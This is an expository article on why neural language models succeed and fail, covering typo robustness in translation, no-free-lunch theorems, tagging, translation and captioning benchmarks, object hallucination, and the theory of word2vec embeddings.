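# The missing theory of deep learning: why neural models of language succeed at some tasks and fail unexpectedly at others

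## What neural models of language are and what a theory must explain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers start these numbers at random values and run a training procedure that gradually adjusts them until the function gives good outputs on a collection of examples. A neural model of language is a neural network that takes in text, produces it, or both. Such models translate, label the words in a sentence as nouns and verbs, caption photographs and hold conversations. During the 2010s they displaced most older methods for these tasks.

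Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no unified framework yet explains its success, although they expect one. Engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error.

### How a network learns from text

A network computes with numbers, so it represents a word as a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called a word embedding. The lists start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network, so that words used in similar contexts, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday", end up with similar lists. Most current systems split rarer words into fragments and give each fragment its own list.

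A layer turns one list of numbers into another. It forms weighted sums of the incoming numbers, adds an offset to each sum, and passes each result through a simple bent curve, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, h the outgoing list, W a table of weights, b a list of offsets and σ the bent curve. Without the bend, a stack of a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can.

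Large language models get most of their training from one task, predicting the next word. The last layer gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The loss is a number that measures how badly the predictions went:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the parameters, n for the number of words predicted, and p_θ for the probability the network gave to the word that actually followed. A word given probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum and one given 1/100 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

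Gradient descent lowers the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. It repeats this step, often millions of times, using a new small batch of text each time.

Two designs, or architectures, matter most for language. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at each word. Anything it retains from the start of a long sentence must survive every update since. A transformer, introduced by researchers at Google in 2017, has no running summary. At each position it computes a weighted average of the information at the other positions in view, with weights that depend on the information there, so the last word can draw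 directly on the first. This operation is called attention, and a transformer stacks many layers of it. Early transformer translation models paired one network that read the source sentence with another that produced the translation word by word. Many recent systems treat the source sentence as text to continue, which makes translation a case of next-word prediction.

Training error is the error on the examples used in training, and test error is the error on examples held back from it. A network with enough parameters could in principle memorise its training examples and be useless on anything else, so test error is the measure that matters. Generalisation means achieving low test error.

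### A translator that breaks on typing errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested some of the best translation systems of the day on transcripts of TED talks. One of them, Nematus, got a BLEU score of 34.22 when translating the German transcripts into English. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, and a score in the thirties usually means the text is readable and mostly faithful. When Belinkov and Bisk replaced one letter in every German word with a letter from a neighbouring key, the score fell to 0.61.

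One typing error in every word is a harsh test, but these systems' scores dropped substantially even when far fewer words were wrong. Real misspellings also lowered scores greatly. Belinkov and Bisk collected enough of them, from Wikipedia's edit history and the writing of people learning German, to replace about 40 per cent of the words in the test, and Nematus scored 10.68 on the result. They also tried a passage with the letters scrambled inside each word. A German speaker who had never seen the passage translated it without trouble, while Nematus copied most of it unchanged.

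Later systems cope far better with typing errors, although nobody designed them to. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared a small model trained only on English and French with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On clean sentences, the small model scored 87.74 and GPT-3.5 scored 88.83 on COMET, a quality metric computed by another neural network. Peters and Martins then swapped neighbouring letters in more and more words and fitted a line to the decline in scores. The fitted loss with every word affected is 71 points for the small model and between 4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. The large open models they tested also held up much better than the small one, and none of them was trained specifically to handle typing errors.

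Neither size nor training on many languages explains the difference. NLLB, a multilingual translation model, handled swapped letters about as well with 1.3 billion parameters as with 3.3 billion, whereas M2M, which is also multilingual and has 1.2 billion, was hurt nearly as much as the small model. Peters and Martins left the cause open.

On clean text, the best system outscored the human reference translation in all three language pairs that experts annotated in the yearly machine translation contest in 2024, as Kim, Park and Kim (2026) point out in *REBEAL*. Typing errors still lower models' scores. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, put errors into a tenth of the words across several tasks, including translation. The smallest of Google's Gemma models lost 9.9 per cent of its score and the largest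 lost 3.7 per cent. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), six open models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 percentage points of accuracy on French questions with missing accents, missing apostrophes or wrong keystrokes.

### Representing, finding, carrying over

A theory of these models must answer three separate questions. Can the network represent the right function, meaning that some setting of its weights would compute it? Does training find such a setting when it starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error? Does the trained network also work on text that was not in its training data? Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), starts from these questions.

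The typing errors show why these should be kept apart. Belinkov and Bisk built one model that represents each word by the plain average of its letters' embeddings. An average ignores order, so "form" and "from" get the same representation, and however much the model is trained, it can tell them apart only by the words around them. This limits what the model can represent, but it is also why scrambled letters do not harm the model.

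Wrong-key typos do harm the model. After training on clean French, it scored 34.26 on clean text but 4.27 on text full of these typos. When Belinkov and Bisk trained the same design on text with such typos, it scored 29.75 on text with typos and 31.88 on clean text. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that handle these typos, but the model trained on clean text did not generalize to them.

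The German results were different. Training on wrong keys alone gave 8.84 on wrong keys, but training on a mixture of wrong keys and scrambled words gave 22.41, so the design could handle wrong keys better than the first training run showed. In French, the mixture was much worse than wrong keys alone (11.09). Nothing about typing errors suggests such a reversal, which seems to depend on where training happens to end up.

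Training the French model on wrong-key errors hardly improved its translation of natural misspellings, which scored 13.16, against 12.58 for the model trained on clean text. Training on a mix of errors did help in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). Each word in training had a 60 per cent chance of staying clean and a 10 per cent chance of each of four artificial errors, and the resulting model translated naturally misspelt text better. Dropped and added letters contributed most of the gain.

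Generalizing to new text of the same kind as the training text is a different problem from generalizing to text of a different kind. In the easier case, the training sentences and the new sentences are drawn from the same probability distribution P. Researchers can measure the error on P directly with held-out sentences, and classical learning theory is largely about how far that error can be from the training error. If the new text comes from another distribution Q, a low error on P puts no limit on the error on Q. This problem is called distribution shift, and Zhao counts it among the questions that do not fit within the classical three.

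A shift that seems small to a human reader can be large for a neural network. Typing one wrong key can give a network that works on word fragments a completely different input, because the misspelt word splits into different fragments, and more of them. In the small English–French model that Peters and Martins tested, one wrong key per word raised the average number of fragments per English word from 1.25 to 2.71.

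### Why no learner suits every dataset

No single learning method is best whatever the data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows why with an example in which someone predicts each morning, from the record of earlier mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Three mornings allow 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. Under any one rule, each morning's prediction is right for one of the two possible outcomes and wrong for the other, so the eight histories match, one to one, the eight possible patterns of right and wrong. The rule is never wrong in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong all three times in one, so its average error is 1/2. The same is true of a rule that always bets against the record so far.

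In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved general versions of this, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Every learner has the same error on examples outside its training set when that error is averaged evenly over all possible ways of labelling the examples. Scientists commonly choose between methods by holding back some data and keeping whichever method predicts it best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) points out that keeping the method that predicts it worst does equally well when averaged over all conceivable problems.

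This result depends on averaging evenly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that an even average describes a world in which the past never bears on the future, so that learning fails there by assumption, and that Wolpert has given no good reason to assume it. Wolpert uses the even average as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a picture of the world. A weaker claim, which needs no average, is that any fixed rule for getting from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such learner thus has an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one solution over another when both fit the data. This bias can be soft, favouring some solutions without ruling any out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) relies on soft biases to argue against the view that deep learning needs a new account of generalisation. Wolpert's formula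 expresses a learner's performance as a product of two lists of numbers, one describing only the learner and the other only the problems the world presents. The learner does well to the extent that the two lists align.

For real data they seem to line up quite well, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues offer a reason in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random string of bits has at most about a one in half a million chance of having a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections, and most of these label sets shrank to far less than the size random labels would need. Networks are also biased towards simplicity. Even language models with random, untrained weights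 favour simple number sequences over complicated ones. None of this explains the typing errors, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and unusual test examples on which a trained model fails.

"Simple" also describes far more than language, so an explanation of why these models suit language has to identify a property of language, a feature of the architecture or training, and how the two fit together. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for such a fit by training GPT-2 small, an early transformer from OpenAI, on English and on altered versions of English that no community could plausibly speak. Some versions put the words in random order, some shuffled them in a fixed but arbitrary way, and others placed the marker for a verb's number and tense four words after the verb. The models learned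 English more efficiently than the scrambled versions. One possible reason is information locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to be close together. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) lists it among the biases that make language models good at language.

The finding may not generalize. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that the same method finds no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, since each real language groups with its own impossible variants. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, accept that the evidence is mixed and propose testing models with reduced memory. Many current models have, in effect, perfect memory over long stretches of text, and reducing it might strengthen their preference for locality and bring them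 closer to human language.

### What would count as an explanation

That proposal is valuable largely because it could turn out wrong. Anyone can explain a model's success or failure after the fact by saying that its bias did or did not suit the data. The no-free-lunch theorem makes such explanations hard to dispute but nearly uninformative. They become informative when someone states the bias beforehand and uses it to predict a quantity or a failure that nobody has yet measured. Simon and colleagues similarly require a theory to make predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can check, and to be explicit about where it stops applying. Researchers disagree about whether any general theory can meet that demand.

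A reasonable first guess is that the translation systems' scores dropped because their training text held few typing errors, and the French retraining supports this. But this explanation doesn't predict the size of the drop or account for why NLLB held up and M2M did not. The slopes that Peters and Martins fitted do measure the drop, but only for systems they had already tested. A satisfactory explanation would use the training text, architecture and training recipe to predict, before any test, how many points a system loses when every word has one wrong key, and which of two similar systems loses more.

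## Where the models succeeded and failed in tagging, translation and captioning

Neural models of language make mistakes on several kinds of input, including text with typing errors. In tagging, translation and image captioning, networks caught up with older methods between 2011 and 2015. Researchers then found sentences and photographs on which the same networks did very badly. Most of those networks were tiny by current standards, so researchers could retrain them many times and see what changed.

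### Tagging

A tagger labels each word in a sentence. In part-of-speech tagging the label is grammatical, such as "plural noun" for "cats". Before neural networks, researchers designed the inputs to taggers by hand, choosing word endings, neighbouring tags and combinations of two or three words. One such system labelled 97.24 per cent of words correctly in a standard test made from the Wall Street Journal, and *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) used it as the benchmark.

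Their own network used word embeddings instead. It took a window of five words, looked up 50 numbers for each word, added five more for capitalisation, and passed the result through a layer of 300 units to get a score for each of 45 tags. It also learned a score for each pair of neighbouring tags. After training on 912,344 labelled words, it tagged 96.37 per cent of the 129,654 test words correctly, making about 1,100 more mistakes than the benchmark.

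The network's weak point was its word embeddings. It had to learn five million numbers for its 100,000-word dictionary, but the most common 15 per cent of words make up about 90 per cent of the newspaper text, so the training data contained very few examples of most words. In one network trained only on labelled text, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "Blackstock".

Collobert and colleagues then trained a second network on 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters. This network gave a score f(x) to a window x of 11 words. Training pushed the score of a real window above that of x′, the same window with a random word in the middle, by minimising

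max{0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′)}

which reaches zero once the real window leads by a full point. Now the neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany. A tagger that started from these embeddings and trained on the same labelled words scored 97.20 per cent. Apart from a larger dictionary, it had the same design as before. So the design could represent the better tagger all along, and the labelled text alone had not led training to it.

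The unlabelled text closed nearly all of the gap between the network and the benchmark in part-of-speech tagging, but less than half of it in semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom around each verb. In role labelling, the network scored 70.99 without the extra text and 74.15 with it. The benchmark, which used six full grammatical analyses of every sentence, scored 77.92. Roles often depend on words far from the verb, whereas a word's part of speech is usually clear from its neighbours.

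Language models seem to learn local information first. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a two-layer recurrent network to predict the next word on 227 million words of Wikipedia. After each pass through the data, they used SVCCA to compare its internal numbers with those of separate networks trained to predict the next word's part of speech, type of meaning, or topic (which of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from). SVCCA finds directions in two sets of numbers that rise and fall together and gives a correlation between 0 and 1. Two language models that differed only in their random starting weights reached about 0.64, which is a practical ceiling for these comparisons.

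In the recurrent layers, the language model most resembled the part-of-speech network, and did so early in training. It least resembled the topic network, and that similarity took the longest to settle. For much of training, the language model resembled the topic network less than it resembled a network trained on shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez suggest that topic depends on remembering content words over long stretches, which the model learns to do only gradually. They studied one small recurrent model, so the order might differ in other designs.

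The part-of-speech taggers were trained on sections 0 to 18 of the Wall Street Journal collection and tested on sections 22 to 24. Later recurrent taggers used the same collection, among them *A Unified Tagging Solution* (2015), whose network reads each sentence in both directions. The scores therefore do not show how well these taggers do on e-mails or contracts. Misspelt text is one known weakness. Belinkov and Bisk cite work from 2017 in which it hurt taggers of word forms much as it hurts translation systems. On the newspaper itself there was little left to gain by 2011, when ten of Collobert's networks voting together reached 97.37 per cent, compared with 97.33 for the best older system.

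### Translation

The leading translation systems before neural networks were phrase-based. They counted how short phrases correspond in translated documents and combined the likely ones. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a pair of recurrent networks instead. The first compressed an English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second produced a French translation from those numbers. Five such systems working together scored 34.81 BLEU on news text, against 33.30 for a phrase-based system, but one alone scored 30.59.

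A fixed-length list should make long sentences harder to translate, and other researchers had found that it did. Sutskever and colleagues reversed the order of the English words, which raised a single system's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6 and left it with no particular trouble on long sentences. Reversal puts the first few English words close to the first few French ones, although the average distance between a word and its translation stays the same. They believe this makes it easier for gradient descent to link the two sentences, but say they have no complete explanation.

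Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected the fixed-length list itself. Their network keeps a separate list h_j for every source word j and computes a new summary c_i for each word i of the translation:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

A small network computes the score e_ij by comparing the state of the translation so far with source position j. The weights α_ij are positive and add up to 1. This was an early form of the attention that transformers use. On English-to-French translation, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. The BLEU score held steady on sentences of 50 words or more, while that of the network without attention dropped sharply. In one test sentence, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention ended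 its translation with the French for "according to his state of health".

It is hard to tell from these two papers how much of the trouble with long sentences came from the limited size of the network's summary of the input. Attention lets the network keep more information about the input. Reversing the input does not, yet it still gained almost five BLEU points, so some of the trouble must have been in training. However, the summary in Sutskever's network was eight times as long as the one in Bahdanau's comparison network, so its size may have been less of a limit there.

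Attention did not fully solve the problem of translating long sentences. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared Nematus, a neural system with attention, with a phrase-based system. On English-to-Spanish news, Nematus did better on sentences of up to about 60 word fragments but worse on longer ones. Past 80 fragments, its translations were about 14 per cent too short.

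The German-to-English translation systems failed most dramatically when the subject matter changed. Each was trained on one of five collections (law, medicine, software, the Koran or film subtitles) and tested on all five. The systems trained on medical text scored 39.4 (neural) and 43.5 (phrase-based) on medical text, but only 3.9 and 10.2 on law. The two kinds of system also fail differently. Given the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the phrase-based medical system produced "Schaue by dich around", which is visibly broken. The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is fluent but unrelated to the source.

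Training on more varied text fixed most of this. A neural system trained on all five collections scored 30.5 on law, close to the law specialist's 31.1, and 45.1 on medicine, better than the medical specialist. Broader training did not always help, however. On software, the system scored 35.3 and the specialist 42.1. The amount of training text also mattered. With under 400,000 words of English–Spanish text, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 24 million words, and with all 386 million it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4.

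Koehn and Knowles also found that a neural translator handled rare words better than a phrase-based system of equal overall quality, contrary to a common belief. The neural system correctly translated 60.1 per cent of words it had never met in training, against 53.2 per cent for the phrase-based one. Splitting words into fragments helps, since a system can then copy an unfamiliar surname piece by piece. Both systems did worst on words that occurred exactly once in training. Verbs were a particular weakness. The neural system translated "einkesselte" ("closed in on") as "stabbed", so a sentence about police surrounding a man became one about police stabbing him.

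Their last finding concerns beam search, the usual way to produce a translation, in which the system keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step and extends each of them. Keeping more of them finds translations with a higher probability under the model, but quality unexpectedly rose only up to a point and then fell, mainly because the translations got shorter. That point ranged from 4 partial translations for Czech to English to around 30 for English to Romanian.

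This happens partly because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers it. Ten words with probability 0.6 each give about 0.006. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to stopping immediately, an empty translation scores higher than a good one, though a narrow search is unlikely to find the empty one. Correcting for length helped in most of the language pairs, but quality still dropped with very wide beams. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes fluent but unrelated output as another result of wide search. In these systems, the most probable sentence was often not the best one, even though they were trained only to raise the probability of good translations.

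Spelling errors hurt commercial systems as well as research ones. In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk found that Google Translate's BLEU score was 38.7 on clean German and 18.6 on German with natural misspellings. Running Google's spell-checker first raised the German score only to 25.0, and it slightly lowered the score in Czech, where a misspelt word often has many plausible corrections. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* reports that training with artificial errors recovered between 20 per cent (Czech) and 50 per cent (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors. This training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of informal text from the web.

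Misspellings harm the output of many later systems much less, as the tests on GPT-3.5 showed, but they still do some harm. The contest organisers now have trouble finding clean news sentences hard enough to distinguish the systems. Their 2024 report, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues' *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The 2025 report, by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

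Current systems largely avoid the problem that wide search causes. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for all 23 translation directions of the 2026 contest. A language model writes a series of candidate translations, each in response to a prompt asking for refinement. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner, so the system never searches for the most probable sentence. On the 2025 test data, this voting clearly beat scoring each candidate separately.

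Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that automatic metrics may favour systems that use another automatic metric to choose among candidate translations. The chosen translation may be one that both metrics score highly. This makes the scores harder to trust, so human evaluation decides the official ranking.

### Captioning

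An image captioner produces a sentence about a photograph. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) treated this as translation, with a picture in place of the source sentence. A network trained to classify photographs turned the picture into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network took that list as its first input and produced the caption word by word. Most of the training and testing used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. An improved version (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) shared first place with a Microsoft team in the 2015 COCO captioning contest.

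The original system's captions scored 27.7 BLEU on COCO, while human captions scored 21.7 when compared with other human captions of the same photograph. But when people rated captions from 1 to 4 on a second collection, Flickr8k, the system averaged 2.37 and the human captions 3.89. BLEU rewards wording that many people would use, and the network was good at finding it. Its top caption was already in the training set 80 per cent of the time. The COCO system also did badly on SBU, a collection of captions written by the photographs' owners. Its single-word BLEU score there was 16, compared with 28 for a system trained on SBU.

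If so many captions are old sentences, a captioner may only need to look them up. In *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) built a system that captions each new photograph by copying. It finds the hundred or so most similar training photographs, pools their captions, and copies the one that best agrees with the rest. Among eight automatic systems on the COCO test, it ranked second on BLEU (27.9), ahead of Vinyals's captioner (27.2), and second on CIDEr, a similar measure that gives more weight to rare phrases.

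People judged 27.6 per cent of the copied captions to be at least as good as a human's, compared with 34.0 per cent of those from a system that writes its own, although the two systems had almost the same BLEU score. Copying did better than writing new captions on photographs that closely resembled training photographs, but worse on unusual ones. Its performance also depended on how similarity between photographs was measured. It scored 9.0 with a classic hand-designed measure and 26.0 with features from a network trained to predict caption words, so even the copying system relied on a network to learn which pictures are alike.

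Captioning models also mention objects that are not in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, checked captions against the objects that annotators had marked or mentioned in each COCO photograph. Their measure, CHAIR, gives both the share of named objects that are absent from the picture and the share of captions that name at least one absent object. The second share ranged from 7.4 to 17.7 per cent across the systems they tested.

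The captioners' errors reflect which words often appear together. "Sitting" often came before a table that wasn't in the picture, and a real cat came with a laptop that wasn't there. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by training a language model on the captions alone, without pictures, and checking how highly it ranked each wrong word. The captioners that made the most errors tended to make the ones this language model would have made. In one captioner they followed through training, the early errors matched the language model and the later ones matched a model that saw only the picture, so it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the image.

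They also retested four captioners on photographs containing pairs of objects that never appeared together in the training captions, much as tests such as SCAN give language models new combinations of familiar words. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose for three of the four, in one case from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent. It fell for the fourth, but that captioner's object detector had already been trained on those photographs. When researchers gave the captioner that had started at 8.4 per cent further training to raise its CIDEr score directly, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with an absent object also rose, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent.

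Larger models still fail in this way. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR to test vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, and proposes a way to restore the balance between the two. The test is harder now, because researchers ask for detailed descriptions of up to 512 word fragments, whereas the captions of 2018 had about nine words. If each named object has a one in twenty chance of being absent from the picture, independently of the others, about 10 per cent of captions naming two objects will contain an error, and about 40 per cent of descriptions naming ten. A current model could therefore make fewer errors per object than its predecessors and still produce a higher share of faulty descriptions, so comparing the two periods requires the per-object error rate on the same pictures.

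### Successes, failures and present state

| Task | Success | Failure | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.20% on newspaper text; benchmark 97.24% (Collobert and colleagues) | Misspelt text; the benchmark covers one newspaper only | Newspaper test nearly exhausted by 2011 |
| Translation: long sentences | Attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75 (Bahdanau and colleagues) | Output about 14% too short past 80 fragments (Koehn and Knowles) | Transformers have no fixed-length summary |
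| Translation: new subject matter | 31.1 against 28.4 for phrase-based, with ample data | Medical system scored 3.9 on law | Broader training text repaired most of it in 2017 |
| Translation: spelling | 34.22 on clean German | 3.39 with two letters swapped in each longer word (Belinkov and Bisk) | Much reduced in large models, still measurable |
| Translation: wide search | Narrow search improves quality | Wider search gives shorter, worse output | Avoided by choosing among candidates (Wu and colleagues) |
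| Captioning | BLEU 27.7; human captions 21.7 (Vinyals and colleagues) | 7.4 to 17.7% of captions name an absent object (Rohrbach and colleagues) | Persists; tests now use much longer descriptions |

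## Word vectors: what training computes and why analogies appear

Collobert's second network placed "France" beside Austria and Belgium after training on unlabelled text, although its training objective did not involve countries. For word2vec, a simpler way of learning word embeddings, researchers can now calculate the finished embeddings from counts of which words occur near each other. They can also calculate the order in which training builds them up. Both results help explain why embeddings can solve analogies, and recent work uses these results to explain some of the structure inside large language models.

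### From word pairs to vectors

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec in 2013. Like Collobert's network, it learns by contrasting real text with random substitutes, but it uses only pairs of words. It pairs each word in the text with every neighbour within a certain distance. Each word has two embeddings, or vectors. One, v, is used when the word is the centre of a pair, and the other, c, when it is the neighbour. The entries of both vectors start as small random numbers.

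Suppose "crown" occurs near "king". The program computes the dot product x of v_king and c_crown by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The dot product is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The pair adds log(1 + e^−x) to the loss. The program then draws k random words and adds log(1 + e^x) for each, where x is now the dot product of v_king and that word's c vector. At x = 0, a real pair and a random pair both add 0.69. At x = 2, a real pair adds 0.13 and a random pair adds 2.13. Gradient descent therefore pulls the vectors of real pairs together and pushes those of random pairs apart. After training, people usually keep the v vectors and discard the c vectors.

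Two words can get similar vectors without ever occurring together. "Austria" and "Belgium" share many neighbours, such as "border" and "minister", so training pulls their vectors towards the same c vectors.

In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out where this process would end if every dot product could take its ideal value. Let P(i) be the share of word i in the text, and P(i,j) the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighbours consists of i and j. The average loss from these two words is

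P(i,j) log(1 + e^−x) + k P(i)P(j) log(1 + e^x)

Its slope is zero when e^x = P(i,j) / (k P(i)P(j)), so the best dot product is

x = log [P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. Suppose one word makes up 1 per cent of the text and another 2 per cent. If they occurred independently, they would form 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of all pairs. If they form 0.001 of them instead, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is ln 5, about 1.61. With one random word per real pair, the best dot product is also 1.61. With five random words, it is 1.61 − ln 5 = 0. The shift of ln 5 is the same for every pair of words.

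### Which approximation training finds

Vectors of a practical size cannot reach this optimum. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a PMI table with 100 million entries, but two vectors of 200 numbers for each word give only 4 million numbers. Training can therefore only approximate the table, and Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which approximation it reaches.

The least-squares approximation, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between the dot products and the PMI values, is a poor description of word2vec's vectors. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that least-squares vectors computed from Wikipedia solved 8.4 per cent of a standard set of analogies, while word2vec solved 68.0 per cent. The least-squares vectors do badly because of words that rarely occur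 together. A pair that occurs at a thousandth of the chance rate has a PMI of −6.9, which is 47.7 when squared, while the pair in the example above has a squared PMI of only 2.6. Least squares therefore uses most of the vectors' capacity to fit pairs of words that have little to do with each other.

Karkada and colleagues approximated the loss instead of its optimum. When x is near zero, log(1 + e^−x) is close to 0.69 − x/2 + x²/8, and log(1 + e^x) is close to 0.69 + x/2 + x²/8. The approximation is called quartic because x is itself a product of two weights, so x² multiplies four of them. With this loss and k = 1, the best dot product for a pair of words is

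M*(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

For the example pair, M* is 0.0008/0.0006, or 1.33, which is not far from the PMI of 1.61. But M* always lies between −2 and 2, so the pair that occurs at a thousandth of the chance rate has an M* of −2.0, compared with a PMI of −6.9.

They also gave errors on rare and common pairs equal weight. The real word2vec program does something similar by skipping many occurrences of common words. Its formula keeps only about 16 per cent of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text. Finally, they gave each word one vector instead of two. Apart from a constant factor and a constant term, the loss is then the sum of squared differences between the dot products and M*. Mathematicians have long known how to solve this problem exactly, whereas the version with arbitrary weights is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every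 case efficiently.

Each eigenvector of M* assigns one number to every word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table the eigenvector accounts for. The best word vectors of 200 numbers are built from the 200 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Training finds these patterns one at a time, strongest first, if the starting values are small. The strength of each pattern follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value s²(0) up to λ, and gets about halfway at time

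τ = (1/λ) ln(λ / s²(0))

If s²(0) is 0.001, a pattern with λ = 10 takes ln(10,000)/10, or about 0.92 units of time, to reach half its final strength. One with λ = 2 takes ln(2,000)/2, or about 3.8. Each pattern at first grows exponentially at a rate set by λ, so when the stronger one is half grown, the weaker one has reached only about 0.3 per cent of its final strength. Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as using shorter vectors, because both leave out the weaker patterns. Other kinds of network also tend to find simple solutions first.

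The derivation assumes infinitely small training steps and tiny starting values, and part of the argument for random starting values still lacks a full proof. The Wikipedia experiments used ordinary step sizes and starting values, but the patterns still grew much as the formula predicts. The patterns in the real word2vec mixed slightly.

The Wikipedia text had two billion words. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most common, which covers 53 per cent of the analogy test. Two other tests, MEN and WordSim353, compare how the vectors and people rank word pairs by similarity, with a score of 1 for perfect agreement.

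| Vectors | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Trained on the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Computed directly from M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Least squares on PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Least squares on PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Computing the vectors directly from M* took about ten minutes on a home graphics card, compared with twelve hours of training for the others. Because quite different vectors could get similar scores, Karkada and colleagues also compared the patterns. In word2vec, the words closest to the strongest pattern are names, such as "jones" and "scott". Words about government come next, then words about location, such as "adjacent" and "located". The approximate loss gives the same three topics in the same order. By the hundredth pattern, neither has a recognisable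 theme.

Saphra and Lopez saw a different order in their recurrent model, which picked up parts of speech early and topics late. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Predicting the next word depends heavily on grammar. The word2vec training here used neighbours up to 32 words away and ignored their order, and at that range neighbours mostly have topic in common.

### Why "king − man + woman" lands near "queen"

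The analogy test contains 19,544 questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?" To answer this one, the scoring program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and finds the word whose vector is nearest to the result. Word2vec's training objective has no term that rewards getting these analogies right.

The program does not allow "king", "man" or "woman" as answers. Tal Linzen, a linguist, objected to this rule in 2016. If the vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together, adding their difference to "king" barely changes the vector. The nearest word is then "king", which the rule excludes, so the program can return "queen" just because it is the closest neighbour of "king". A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the difference between "man" and "woman" matches the difference between "king" and "queen".

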